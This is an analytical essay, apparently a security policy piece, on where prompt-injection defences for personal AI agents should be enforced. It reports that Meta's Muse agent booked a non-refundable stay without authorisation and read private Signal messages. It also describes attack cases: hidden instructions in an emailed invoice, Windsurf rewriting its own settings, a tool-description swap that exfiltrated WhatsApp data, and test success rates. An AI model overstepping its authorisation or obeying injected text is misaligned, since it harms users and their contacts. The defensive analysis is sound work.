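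Databases supported such queries long before most websites used them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when few sites had dealt with the risk, and are now rare on websites. He credits "better defaults and better approaches" that followed a decade of breaches. This is an expert's judgement, but he gives no figures and does not separate the effect of defaults from that of training or testing. SQL injection also persists in other software. In 2024, after criminals had used it against a widely used file-transfer product, CISA issued an alert urging software makers to eliminate it.

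Web frameworks extended the approach to other attacks. Ruby on Rails, for example, converts characters that a browser might read as code into harmless text, unless the developer marks the text as safe. It also puts a secret token into the forms it generates and can reject a submission without one, which stops another website from sending requests in a logged-in user's name. Developers get these protections even if they don't know about the attacks.

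Google went further than Rails' default escaping, with a rule that is close to mandatory. Christoph Kern, a security engineer there, has described interfaces that make unsafe code hard to write. One database interface accepts only commands that the programmer wrote out in the source code, so a program that pastes a customer's text into a command will not compile.

The NSA compares MCP to early web protocols, which were also flexible and underspecified when they reached the public, and calls for clearer specifications as well as careful coding. The comparison fits the launch command well. An SDK can distinguish exactly between a command the developer fixed in advance and text that arrives while the application runs, much as Google's database interface does. OX's manifest uses the same technique.

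### Why prompts have no parameterised query

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one parameterised queries provide for SQL injection. A database can process commands and values separately, but a language model has no separate mechanisms for them and predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark external text with tags or train a model to favour instructions from certain sources. Both make attacks harder, but neither guarantees that the model will not follow instructions in external text.

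David C therefore prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", an older term for a program with special privileges that an attacker tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". A developer should then plan as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. For the household assistant, that means assuming that anyone who can email the user can also request payments and unlock the door.

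David C recommends fixed limits, outside the model, on what the system can do. One simple rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading a text should have only the privileges of whoever wrote it. After reading the plumber's email, the household assistant would lose the payment tool, since the plumber has no right to spend the user's money. This defeats the hidden instructions, but it also prevents the assistant from paying the invoice the user asked it to pay. The rule would be too strict as a universal default for a personal assistant, unless the user could restore the privilege for one payment by approving it.

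### What a framework can enforce

Approval by default still works despite the difference between databases and models. To pause before a payment, the framework needs only the name of the requested tool and a rule that this tool requires approval. Nothing in the plumber's email can change that rule. Since the framework cannot judge how risky an unfamiliar tool is, a cautious default would require approval for every tool the developer has not exempted. Only the user knows whether the plumber came, so the end-to-end argument still applies to the approval decision.

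Approvals also need to lapse when a tool changes, and the framework is well placed to detect the change. The NSA warns that after the user approves an MCP server, it can often gain new capabilities without a new approval. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. Researchers used it to extract messages from a WhatsApp account that the assistant could reach through another, trusted server. A framework could store a fingerprint of each tool's description, as direnv does with files, and ask the user again when the description no longer matches. This would not catch a server that changes what it does but keeps its description.

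Isolation also works outside the model, as does information-flow control such as Microsoft's FIDES. An operating system that denied the agent write access to its own configuration file would have stopped the attack on Windsurf, whatever the website had led the model to do.

The precedent of web software gives much less support to built-in detection. A detector has to judge what a text means, and David C warns against filters for known attack phrases because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. Shared code is an advantage for exact safeguards but can be a disadvantage for detection. If every assistant built on a framework uses the same detector, a message that gets past one will probably get past them all. David C hopes that defenders will spot attackers while they refine their attempts, since failed tool calls leave traces in the logs. But if the framework is open source, attackers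 can practise on a private copy, which leaves no traces on the victim's machine.

A framework's developers may still do well to include a detector, because it can reduce how often attacks succeed, but they should not relax the approval rules because of it. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and adds that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains, it may not be a good use for a language model. For example, a household that could not accept that risk for its front door would not connect the lock to the agent.

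## The case for dividing the work and enforcing limits outside the framework

A framework's approval rule protects the user only while the framework's code and settings are intact, and the attack on Windsurf showed that an agent can edit its own settings. An application developer's check has the same weakness if it runs on the same machine as the agent. Supporters of a third position therefore want hard limits enforced where the agent cannot reach them, in the operating system, a sandbox, the network or the service that receives the request. Under this arrangement, each party guards the part it controls, and a failure in the framework or the application should not be enough to empty the user's account.

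### How the Frontier Model Forum divides the work

In its June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum names five parties that help secure an agent and says the guidance for each should match the layers that party controls.

| Party | What the Forum expects of it | Who that is for a self-hosted household assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Anticipate how others will deploy the model, assess general risks, help others add safeguards, and keep working on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning | The company that trained the model |
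| Deployers, who serve the agent to users | Sandbox it, give it only the access it needs, watch for unusual behaviour, check inputs and outputs and, where appropriate, keep logs for investigating incidents | The owner |
| Tool and harness providers | No stated duty, only a definition | OpenClaw's developers and the authors of its add-ons |
| Third parties, such as merchants and websites | They "may be able to detect an agent's scope of authority" | The bank and the lock's maker |
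| Users | Decide what to use the agent for, and grant and revoke its permissions | The owner again |

The owner appears twice because, on a home computer, whoever installed the software takes on the deployer's duties, which come from professional security practice. The Forum accepts that users differ in skill and asks for help educating them. This leaves the layperson with roughly the same responsibility as the application-level position does.

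Oddly, the Forum leaves out this duty for harness providers, even though it calls the harness a natural point for monitoring, logging and enforcement. It also lists memory poisoning among the model developers' tasks, although it defines the harness as the part that manages memory. A company that trains models can make them less likely to rely on a strange note in memory, but it cannot delete the note from someone's home computer.

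The bank's role is uncertain because, if the household assistant signs in with the user's credentials, the bank may be unable to tell that a program is making the request. The Forum points out that common login standards, such as OAuth 2.0, assume a predictable application and a single authenticated party.

The Forum recommends pairing fixed controls with probabilistic ones, because a system with only fixed controls may be too restrictive to be useful. The household assistant could use a classifier that lets in the plumber's invoice and flags the white text, instead of refusing all mail from strangers. When the classifier misses an attack, the fixed controls limit how much the attacker gets.

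One of the Forum's examples is a fixed rule that can work without judging anyone's intentions. Some developers stop their agents from automatically opening any web address that is not already publicly indexed. An attacker trying to steal bank details by putting them in a web address has to create a new address, which the rule blocks. The rule would probably also block legitimate private links, such as a plumber's link to an invoice.

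The Forum also discusses granting each permission for a single task and revoking it right afterwards. It concedes that this works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, which are a large part of what people want from an assistant.

### OpenShell and NemoClaw

In March 2026, NVIDIA released OpenShell, open-source software that runs an agent such as OpenClaw or Claude Code inside a sandbox without changing the agent's code. NemoClaw, released with it, sets up OpenClaw inside OpenShell with the main settings already chosen.

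NVIDIA argues that developers want agents to be safe, capable and autonomous, but that existing approaches reliably deliver only two of the three. A capable agent that needs constant approval is safe but not autonomous. An agent that runs unsupervised with full access is capable and autonomous, but its safety depends on "guardrails living inside the same process they're supposed to be guarding". NVIDIA's OpenShell moves the guardrails into a separate process.

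The operator writes a policy in a text file. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the policy's network section lists the addresses the agent may contact and the programs that may contact each one. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes two components that apply the policy. A gateway (unrelated to OpenClaw's program of the same name) stores the policy outside the sandbox. A supervisor starts inside each sandbox, fetches the policy, and then launches the agent with reduced privileges.

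For the household assistant, this would limit several things:

- Files: the operating system's kernel, its innermost part, refuses access to any folder the policy does not list, so the assistant could read its own notes but not the family's tax records.
- Processes: the agent runs without administrator rights, and the kernel blocks operations that would help it break out of the sandbox.
- Network: every connection passes through a proxy, an intermediary program that refuses any destination the policy does not list.
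- Credentials: the agent holds only a placeholder for the bank's access key. The supervisor substitutes the real key after the request passes its checks, so hidden instructions cannot make the assistant reveal a key it never had.
- Model traffic: a router can keep sensitive context on a local model and use a cloud model only when the policy allows.

The agent cannot simply go around the proxy. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that the sandbox has its own isolated network, where programs can reach only the proxy. The proxy also fingerprints each program the first time it connects and refuses later connections if someone has replaced the program.

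The agent also cannot rewrite the policy. To change the limits on files and processes, the operator has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one. Only the operator can change network rules while the agent runs, though an agent that hits a limit can propose a change for a person to approve. NVIDIA describes the enforcement as something that "cannot be influenced by model output". That is true of the proxy, but model output can influence the person who approves changes. An agent under an attacker's influence could propose a new address with a plausible reason, and approval widens the policy for as long as that sandbox exists. To help with the review, NVIDIA offers a prover that uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within the operator's boundaries and, if not, gives a concrete action that exceeds them.

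### How much the defaults protect

The strength of these limits depends on settings, as it does inside a framework. OpenShell can allow ordinary web requests that read from a service and block those that write to it. But by default, its proxy only logs requests that break such a rule and lets them through. NVIDIA recommends starting this way so that the operator can check the rules before enforcing them. On Linux kernels older than 5.13, the sandbox also starts without file limits by default. It records a serious warning, but the operator can set it to refuse to start instead.

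NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, part of the NemoClaw documentation, lists what OpenClaw can reach under the standard settings. The baseline allows access to NVIDIA's model service, OpenClaw's own sites, the ClawHub marketplace and a software package registry. The installer offers three tiers on top of this baseline. "Restricted" adds nothing. "Balanced", the default, adds programming resources and web search. "Open" adds services such as Telegram, Slack and Outlook.

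Under the default, the assistant cannot read mail or receive chat app messages. To build the household assistant, the owner has to choose the loosest tier or add those services individually, and then write rules for the bank and the lock, which no tier includes. The assistant then meets all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta again. NVIDIA warns that every allowed address is a possible route for stolen data, and a mail service is an especially effective one because it can deliver to anybody.

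The sandbox would still stop the attacker from sending the bank statements to an address outside the list, reading files in other folders or taking the bank key. But most of the examples in NVIDIA's documentation concern programmers and companies, whose agents often need only a few known services. A personal assistant needs a wide range of services, so its policy has to allow more of them.

### OpenClaw's own limits

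OpenClaw's developers have added protections closer to the agent. *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, a post on the project's blog, describes two of them, fs-safe and Proxyline.

fs-safe is a shared library of file operations. A plugin that uses it can write inside its own folder, and an attempt to write outside that folder fails. This mainly protects against mistakes by honest programmers. The team states that fs-safe "is not a sandbox", because a plugin that may run arbitrary commands can still use those commands to change other files. OpenShell's file limits, by contrast, apply to everything that runs in the sandbox, including code the agent has just written.

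Proxyline sends OpenClaw's ordinary network traffic through a proxy, which can allow or block each connection as it is made. The team had first tried checking each web address before OpenClaw fetched it. But a computer looks up where an address leads once for the check and again for the fetch, and an attacker can change the answer in between, so an address that passed the check as a public website could then lead to a private machine.

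The operator has to supply that proxy and its rules. The team writes that Proxyline only routes traffic, while the proxy enforces the rules. It calls Proxyline "not a perfect cage" because some kinds of network connection, and separate programs that the agent starts, can bypass it. In OpenShell, those programs could reach only the proxy on their network.

fs-safe needs no configuration and reaches everyone who updates OpenClaw, while OpenShell gives stronger protection to the smaller number who install it and maintain a policy. An owner can use both.

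### An app's right to refuse

The apps an agent reads can also enforce limits. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, wants apps to be able to block agents that are part of the operating system or use its permissions. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, had already called for developer-level opt-outs in a July 2025 speech in Geneva, according to Observer's *Signal Chief Meredith Whittaker Sounds Alarm On Agentic A.I.’s Privacy Threat* (2025).

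Whittaker repeated the demand in a blog post on 20 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026), Signal asks Apple, Google and Microsoft for a documented way to opt out of AI access to an app's screen content, files, notifications and programming interfaces without breaking the app's core functions. It also wants them to properly document how agents access data, because its developers had spent months investigating Android and iOS to work this out.

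Signal also added its own blocks, which Whittaker calls "incomplete". On iOS 27, the app blocks screenshots to stop Apple's Siri AI from reading conversations on the screen. On Android, Signal turns on a similar protection when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. The company says it cannot reliably block screenshots on Mac. TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats* also quotes Signal's warning about "more sneaky ways" for an agent to reach messages, such as retrieving files already on the device.

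The best argument for such a refusal is that it protects the user's friends, who cannot change the settings on the user's phone. Signal lets users turn its protection off, but warns them that doing so may also expose their contacts' messages.

These protections also have drawbacks. Blocking screenshots inconveniences people who want to save a joke or an address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats* notes that some agents from other companies read apps through accessibility settings, which exist for assistive tools. An app that refused everything using those settings would also shut out a blind user's screen reader. A right to refuse could also serve commercial interests. Whittaker's own example in 2025 was Spotify, which would not want other companies to have its data. A music service or a shop could use the same opt-out to keep customers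 from using an assistant of their choice.

The digital rights group EFF argues that AI built into a device should never have access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. This protects a user who has not thought about the question, but it gives the friend in the conversation no say.

The case for outside enforcement depends on separating the agent from whatever restrains it, but Apple and Google each make both an operating system and an assistant that runs on it. Signal does not think confidential computing, which protects data during processing, solves this problem, because the AI providers would still decide how much privacy users get. Infosecurity Magazine reports that both companies are in contact with Signal, which is "cautiously optimistic" about some of the major providers.

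### What an outside limit cannot judge

A sandbox that lets the assistant send email or make payments cannot determine whether the user wanted a particular message or payment. OpenShell's rules for ordinary web requests check the type of request and the path within the service, so they would not detect a thief's account number in the body of the request.

This matters even without an attacker. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* summarises a Reuters investigation of Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. One Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without authorisation. A network rule that let Muse use Airbnb would also have allowed the booking. OpenClaw's team describes the same limit in its own approval rules. A fixed list of allowed commands does not show whether a command fits the current task, whereas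 users care about the question "did I want this to happen?"

The service that receives the request has more information than a sandbox does. The bank can see that the account is new and the amount unusual, and Meow's approval step shows that a service can hold a payment until the owner approves it. But a bank has no record of the conversation in which the user asked to pay the plumber. The application has to send some information about the user's intention to the service that enforces the limit, and applications and banks would have to agree on how to send it.

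### When a task belongs to nobody

Shared responsibility can also let each party blame another. In the Muse investigation, for example, a Meta employee said that Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, which she had not knowingly connected to the agent. Reuters then tested this with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On Android, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it used accessibility and screenshot tools, with permissions the user had granted during setup. Reuters found that an iPhone blocked equivalent requests.

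Meta answered that Muse could reach other apps only through permissions that users had explicitly granted. Google said that Android users must deliberately grant access to notifications. Even if both statements are true, they do not answer the employee's question, because a person who allows an agent to see notifications may not realise that this includes a private message from a sister. Signal had the strongest reason to prevent agents from seeing such messages, but it had no documented way to do so.

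Apple tightened the permissions in a test version of macOS on 16 November. The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026) reports that an Apple update closed the route Muse had used on the Mac, although Apple said that permissions users had already granted would remain in effect. A fix in the operating system reaches every agent running on it, which is an advantage over fixing one framework at a time. But the fix came after journalists had tested the product, and nobody involved had been responsible for running that test before launch.

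Dividing the work therefore requires someone to check the whole system, including the combined permissions that no single party sees in full. For a company, that may be its security team, but the Forum does not say who should do it for a household.

### The questions that divide the three positions

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that people can investigate, and different answers favour different places for a safeguard.

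One open question is what people do about the gaps a framework leaves. A flexible framework does little harm if application developers and owners usually add the missing protections, but if most keep the settings they receive, the defaults matter more than the documentation. Enforcement outside the framework has the same problem, because a sandbox protects only the people who run one.

The division of work also depends on whether anyone can handle prompt injection without knowing the application. A detector or a labelling system such as Microsoft's FIDES belongs in the framework if it works equally well for a help desk and a household. If the right rule depends on which tools the assistant combines and whom it should trust, the application developer has to write at least part of it. If attacks still get through, the limits on accounts and networks determine how much damage they do.

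The positions also differ over which software should record the user's wishes. The user knows that the plumber came, but software has to ask, record the answer and apply it later. A framework can offer the same approval prompt in every application. The application can ask in terms that fit the task, and the bank can ask somewhere the agent does not control. The user may then have to answer three questions about one payment.

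Limits on memory are harder to enforce outside the framework. An operating system can keep the assistant's notes in a locked folder, but it cannot distinguish a correct account number from one an attacker planted. The framework writes and retrieves the notes, the application developer chooses what to keep, and the user may be the only person who would recognise a mistake. Whoever controls deletion also affects the friends and relatives described in the notes.

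Finally, people disagree about which actions must always wait for a person's approval. If some actions are dangerous in every home, it makes sense to require approval for them, preferably somewhere the operator cannot remove the requirement. Unlocking a front door looks like a good candidate, and the lock's maker could require a code from the resident each time. That would work well for the plumber's visit at three, but badly for a resident who connected the lock because they cannot easily get up or reach a phone.

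## What frameworks ship by default and what developers and users add

To find out whether application developers and owners add the protections a framework leaves out, we need to know the framework's defaults and what people change. Framework developers document their defaults fairly well. There is less evidence on what people change, and most of it concerns application developers more than owners.

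### Two personal assistants compared

OpenClaw and OpenJarvis both serve individuals, but their developers chose nearly opposite defaults for approval. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built OpenJarvis around models that run on the user's own hardware.

| Safeguard | OpenClaw | OpenJarvis |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against prompt injection | On by default: labels outside text as untrusted. Available: a sandbox and a separate agent for reading untrusted mail | Available: its developers' paper describes a screen for tool results, but the user guide lists no setting for one |
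| User consent | Available: approval before commands. The default is never to ask | On by default: confirmation before a tool runs. Mandatory: a login step for each account the user connects |
| Control of memory | On by default: keeps notes from untrusted sources out of long-term memory. Available: deletion by session | On by default: leaves password and key files out when it indexes a folder |
| Escalation | Available: one mode refers doubtful commands to a person | On by default, but only as the same confirmation that precedes any tool |

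Mandatory protections are rare in both products. According to OpenJarvis' *Security*, the file-reading tool refuses to open private keys, password files and similar credentials, and developers cannot turn this off within the tool. Anyone who needs unrestricted access has to configure the agent without that tool.

Toolkits for programmers are built on different assumptions, since programmers expect to choose safeguards themselves. Microsoft's Agent Framework, for instance, leaves both tool approval and FIDES to the developer. Anthropic's Claude Code starts with stricter settings. Its mode that reviews every action has the configuration value "default", which Anthropic also uses for SDK integrations. A rule that denies a tool applies even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, so instructions in a prompt cannot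 grant access.

Claude Code also has an automatic mode for people who want fewer interruptions. According to Anthropic, a classifier in this mode blocks anything "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". It runs after the fixed rules, which can themselves block an action or prompt the user. This suits a programmer whose files are mostly in one project. But the household assistant's payment to the plumber is hard to reverse and goes to an outside party, so the same classifier could well block what the user asked for. A default that works for one kind of agent can need rewriting for another, even when both use the same loop.

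### OpenClaw's defaults for access and for action

OpenClaw's *Security* claims that the software "ships with conservative defaults", which is mostly fair for access. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent, and group chats have to be on a list of allowed groups. The document names the exceptions, including container images (ready-made packages for running the software in isolation), which listen on the network by default.

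Once a message has passed those checks, the defaults are much looser. Commands run without approval, the sandbox is off, and an agent with the messaging tool can send messages across conversations and between chat services. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that "Nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default." The two statements are compatible only if "conservative" refers to whose messages reach the agent.

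The assistant itself fetches the plumber's forged invoice, so the forger doesn't have to break in. By default, OpenClaw puts outside text between markers that identify it as external and untrusted. It also removes certain character sequences that some self-hosted models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn, so an email cannot pose as a system message that way. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes this removal as closing one specific bypass and tells operators to keep their other controls.

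For mail, they recommend a separate reader agent with few or no tools, which summarises untrusted messages for the main agent. The owner has to create the reader, restrict its tools and put it in a sandbox. The owner also has to specify which agents may contact each other, because by default every agent can message every other. OpenClaw opens a new session for each incoming Gmail message, but if the owner only connects the mailbox, the agent in that session reads strangers' mail with all its usual tools.

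Approval works much the same way. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five settings for commands, from "deny", which blocks them all, to "full", which runs them all without a prompt. It recommends "auto" as the default for programming agents that need useful access to the computer, but the default for a trusted single operator is "full".

In "auto" mode, OpenClaw immediately runs any command that matches a list the operator has approved. An automatic reviewer checks all other commands and can approve them, passing a request to a person only when it cannot safely decide. If a command needs a person's approval and no approval screen is reachable, OpenClaw refuses it unless the operator has chosen otherwise. For a command on a paired device, OpenClaw stores the exact command, folder and session when it creates the request. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, it rejects the run if the caller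 later changes any of these, and it refuses to run a script that has changed since the approval.

OpenClaw's developers have already written a fairly careful safeguard, but owners have to turn it on. This makes the case for leaving the choice to owners look better than it would if each owner had to write the code. But the safeguard covers only commands run on a computer. If the household assistant pays through a dedicated banking tool, the owner has to restrict that tool separately.

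OpenClaw's defaults are strictest for memory. A background process called dreaming reviews the assistant's daily notes and promotes some of them into long-term memory. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, it accepts only material from the owner or the agent and excludes anything with an untrusted origin. However, the developers acknowledge that OpenClaw does not track where content came from within a turn that the owner starts, so text the agent derives from a web page gets the owner's level of trust. If the user asks for a summary of the plumber's email, a false account number in the summary can therefore be treated as information from the user.

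### OpenJarvis keeps its safeguards outside the specification

OpenJarvis describes an assistant in a single configuration, called the specification, with five parts. Intelligence is the model, Engine is the software that runs it, and Agents covers the agent loop and its prompts. Tools & Memory covers connections and stored information, and Learning is the method for improving the other four. None of the five is a safeguard, and the security settings are in a separate section of the configuration file. The paper's two example assistants use the same security settings.

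The separation matters because OpenJarvis can rewrite its own specification. A large cloud model reads records of failed tasks, sorts the failures into clusters and proposes changes to any of the four editable parts. OpenJarvis then tests each change on tasks it has held back. Write G(S) for the score of specification S on those tasks, and G with a subscript for the score on one cluster. A change aimed at cluster c, which turns S into S′, passes if

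G_c(S′) > G_c(S), and G_k(S′) ≥ G_k(S) − 0.01 for every other cluster k.

The rule requires the targeted failures to become rarer and no other kind of task to get worse by more than one percentage point. It has no safety requirement. A change that gave a mail-reading assistant the tool for making web requests would complete Willison's lethal trifecta, yet it would pass if the assistant then solved more test tasks. This follows from the published rule, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues do not report it happening. Adding attacks to the held-back tasks would be an easy fix.

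The security layer would still apply to the changed assistant. According to the paper, it scans outgoing requests for personal data and credentials, screens tool results for hostile instructions, checks web addresses against a list, and runs code in isolated containers. To limit what the cloud model sees during the search, OpenJarvis redacts sensitive details from the records and, by default, leaves out records from sources marked sensitive. The developers write that the guardrails "are not foolproof".

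According to its April 2026 user guide, OpenJarvis scans for secrets and personal information by default, but its default response to a finding is only a warning. It records the event and passes the text on unchanged. Owners can choose to redact the text or block the message instead.

A mail assistant shows why the developers might hesitate to make either blocking or redaction the default. The scanner for personal information flags every email address, so in blocking mode the assistant could hardly process a mailbox. With redaction, it would see a placeholder instead of the plumber's address and could not reply. The scanner also looks for US social security numbers, US phone numbers and the major credit cards, but has no pattern for European bank account numbers. Even the strictest setting, which would remove most of the assistant's usefulness, would not protect a European account number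 on the invoice.

It is also unclear whether scanning is on by default. The guide describes it as enabled in the standard configuration, whereas OpenJarvis' *Security Architecture* describes it as opt-in and "Composable, not mandatory". The second description is probably meant for programmers who use OpenJarvis as a library and wrap the model themselves. A developer who read only one of the two could easily be wrong about whether scanning is on.

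OpenJarvis's strongest default is requiring confirmation before a tool runs, a protection that OpenClaw's owners have to switch on. The default is a poor fit for one of the uses that Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe, a scheduled morning summary of email, calendar and news, since the user may be asleep when the confirmation requests appear. An owner who wants the summary has a reason to turn the setting off for everything.

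### What developers add

Other agent projects show whether developers add protections on their own initiative. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) covers 157 open-source projects, including 31 personal assistants that work over one or more chat channels. The researchers found the projects by searching GitHub for phrases such as "AI agent" and by following curated lists and related projects. Each project had at least 100 stars in May 2026, used a language model, contained something a person could run, and let the model act in at least one way, such as running commands or editing files.

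Reviewers read each project's documentation, source code, settings and tests. They began with a varied subset, wrote a card for each recurring behaviour, and grouped the cards into labels. The labels fell into four layers: where an agent can act, what restrains it, what the tests check, and in which situations untrusted text could lead to a sensitive action. Reviewers applied a label only when they could point to something in the project's files, and they recorded an ability, such as running commands, separately from any control over it. Automated searches and a language model helped find candidates, which people then checked. Dai and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often two reviewers would label a project the same way.

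In 152 of the 157 projects, the reviewers found several routes to similar authority. The household assistant would be an example if it could pay a bill through a banking tool, through a command, or by clicking through the bank's website. Dai and colleagues call this problem "inconsistent control across overlapping action paths". They counted projects where the problem can arise, and did not test whether a control on one route failed to cover another.

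Developers had usually added safeguards. Of the 152 projects, 142 had approval or authorisation controls, 106 had a sandbox or other isolation, and 101 had explicit rules about permitted actions. Safeguards were more common than the objection about careless developers implies.

Some projects in the study lacked the control that most directly addresses a risk they faced. Of the 155 projects where credentials could leak through settings, 56 had no means of managing or redacting secrets. Of the 153 projects where an agent might reach files outside its workspace, 46 had no isolation. In one project, HexStrike AI, the reviewers recorded an unauthenticated network route that could reach the computer's command line.

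In another common pattern, found in 123 projects, an action that a person checks during a conversation might also be reachable through an automatic mode, a setup script or a programming interface. For example, the household assistant could ask before each payment while the user is chatting, then pay without asking during its six o'clock inbox check. Of those projects, 114 had approval controls, but the figure doesn't show whether the controls covered both modes.

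Testing lagged further behind. Ordinary software tests were present in 137 projects and security or safety tests in 95, but only eight projects had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. One of them, Nous Research's personal assistant Hermes Agent, has such tests for its scheduled tools and bundled skills. A developer who never tries an attack has little way of knowing whether an approval rule holds when an attacker is influencing the model.

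All these figures show only whether a mechanism is visible in the code. Dai and colleagues state that they did not measure whether the mechanisms work, and the counts don't show whether a control is on by default. A project with OpenClaw's settings would count as having approval controls, although most of its users might never see an approval prompt. The 142 are therefore good evidence that developers write approval code, but they don't show how many people it protects.

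The sample is also weighted away from personal use. Of the 157 projects, 72 are programming agents and 31 are assistants, and the study gives no separate results for the assistants. The 100-star threshold excludes the small assistants that laypeople build for themselves. Critics of application-level responsibility worry most about these builders.

### The same model in a different framework

In April, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) published evidence in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* that how safely a model behaves depends on the framework it runs in. They ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five products derived from it: AutoClaw, QClaw, KimiClaw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw. The tests fall into 13 categories, which follow an attack from the first survey of a system to data theft and disruption. Chinese technology companies sell or host all five derivatives, including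 Tencent's QClaw, which lets people control a computer through WeChat.

When OpenClaw and KimiClaw both ran the model Kimi-K2.5, lateral movement attacks succeeded 8.33 per cent of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67 per cent in KimiClaw. These attacks spread from one computer to others on the same network, which in a home would mean getting from the assistant's small computer to a family laptop. Attacks that fetch and install outside tools succeeded 14.29 per cent of the time in OpenClaw and 57.14 per cent in KimiClaw.

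KimiClaw is Moonshot AI's cloud service, built on the OpenClaw framework. Its web page has a filter that rejects messages containing certain sensitive terms, such as the location of a system's password file. But Moonshot AI also added ways for the agent to act, including a web terminal and file transfer, and the product did worse on these tests. Companies that build on a framework may therefore not make it safer, even when they add protections. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools, its greater persistence over several steps and its more permissive behaviour while running.

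That explanation is plausible but untested. KimiClaw and OpenClaw differ in many ways, and Wang and colleagues did not test each difference separately. The environment may account for part of the gap, since a cloud machine with a terminal offers different opportunities from a desktop installation. The numbers are also small. Rates of 8.33 and 66.67 per cent match one and eight successes in twelve attempts, and 14.29 and 57.14 per cent match one and four in seven.

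Changing the model inside OpenClaw also affected the results. With GPT-5.4-Mini, no attempt to steal data or fetch outside tools succeeded. With Kimi-K2.5, data theft succeeded 20 per cent of the time and credential theft 28.57 per cent. A rate of 20 per cent could be one success in five attempts, so the difference in data theft may reflect only one or two tests. Reconnaissance attacks still succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time with GPT-5.4-Mini. Across all six products, the average success rate for reconnaissance and discovery was above 65 per cent, because listing accounts or looking for other machines on the network resembles ordinary maintenance.

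The other headline figures are less informative about frameworks. Credential theft succeeded 85.71 per cent of the time on QClaw, but QClaw ran on Claude Sonnet 4 while AutoClaw ran on GLM-4.6V. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of a bad score is due to the framework and how much to the model.

The test by Wang and colleagues is also limited as evidence about personal use. The examples they discuss are largely harmful requests that look like debugging, diagnosis or permission checks, and OpenClaw's developers would answer that anyone able to make such requests is, by design, a trusted operator. The test is still informative about an agent that has absorbed an attacker's instructions from an email, but success rates for direct requests may not carry over to instructions hidden in content such as an invoice.

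Even with these limits, the results make it hard to call a framework neutral. They also cast doubt on the idea that its developers can settle safety once for everyone, because an owner who switches models to save money changes how often attacks succeed without touching a security setting. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found a similar dependence for accuracy. A restriction that applies whatever the model decides, such as a blocked network address, still works when the model changes.

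### The dispute over Agents of Chaos

Steinberger objects that *Agents of Chaos*, the February 2026 paper on attacks against OpenClaw agents, tested agents with guardrails disabled, broad command-line access and no sandbox. On OpenClaw's blog, he also objects that the agents had administrator-level access and that untrusted people used agents designed for one trusted person. He does not deny that the researchers "found ugly failures". He adds that the paper now briefly acknowledges that guardrails were disabled, but that headlines about the paper never mentioned this.

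Some of these conditions differ from what an ordinary owner gets. Pairing codes normally keep strangers from reaching the agent unless the owner lets them in. According to Steinberger, the researchers also chose to disable the guardrails. Failures that depended on strangers having access or on disabled guardrails are poor evidence about OpenClaw's defaults.

The missing sandbox, by contrast, is OpenClaw's default. It is less clear whether the broad command access was also a default. An April 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes running commands without approval as "now the default host behavior". The word "now" suggests that an earlier version required approval, or at least restricted commands more, and the researchers did their work before the end of February. They may have loosened a setting that the developers loosened soon afterwards. If so, Steinberger's objection was accurate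 at the time, but the difference it describes has since disappeared.

His objection also doesn't refute the main point about defaults. He argues that a careful operator would have kept the guardrails, turned on the sandbox and given each group of people its own agent, but critics who want built-in safeguards are worried about operators who do none of this. The experiment shows what can happen when someone removes the protections and shares the agent, but not how many owners do so.

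A household can end up with a similar arrangement without anyone intending an attack. An owner may add a partner, a teenager and a lodger to the assistant's chat, then get tired of a restriction and remove it for everyone. OpenClaw advises separating people who do not trust each other, which would mean running several assistants in one home.

### What owners do with the settings

For personal users, the closest thing to a measurement is the number of installations reachable from the public internet. TechRadar's and Xataka's figures measure different things, since TechRadar counts only installations without authentication, and an exposed installation may still require a password.

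These counts are more informative because OpenClaw's current default is to accept connections only from the computer it runs on. If an installation can be reached from the internet, its owner usually changed that setting, used a container image, put the assistant behind a service that forwards traffic to it, or installed a version with different defaults. Owners do several of these things to reach the assistant from a phone or from work. People do change settings, and at least some of the changes make the installation less safe. The LangFlow installations that OX Security found open to the internet are a similar case.

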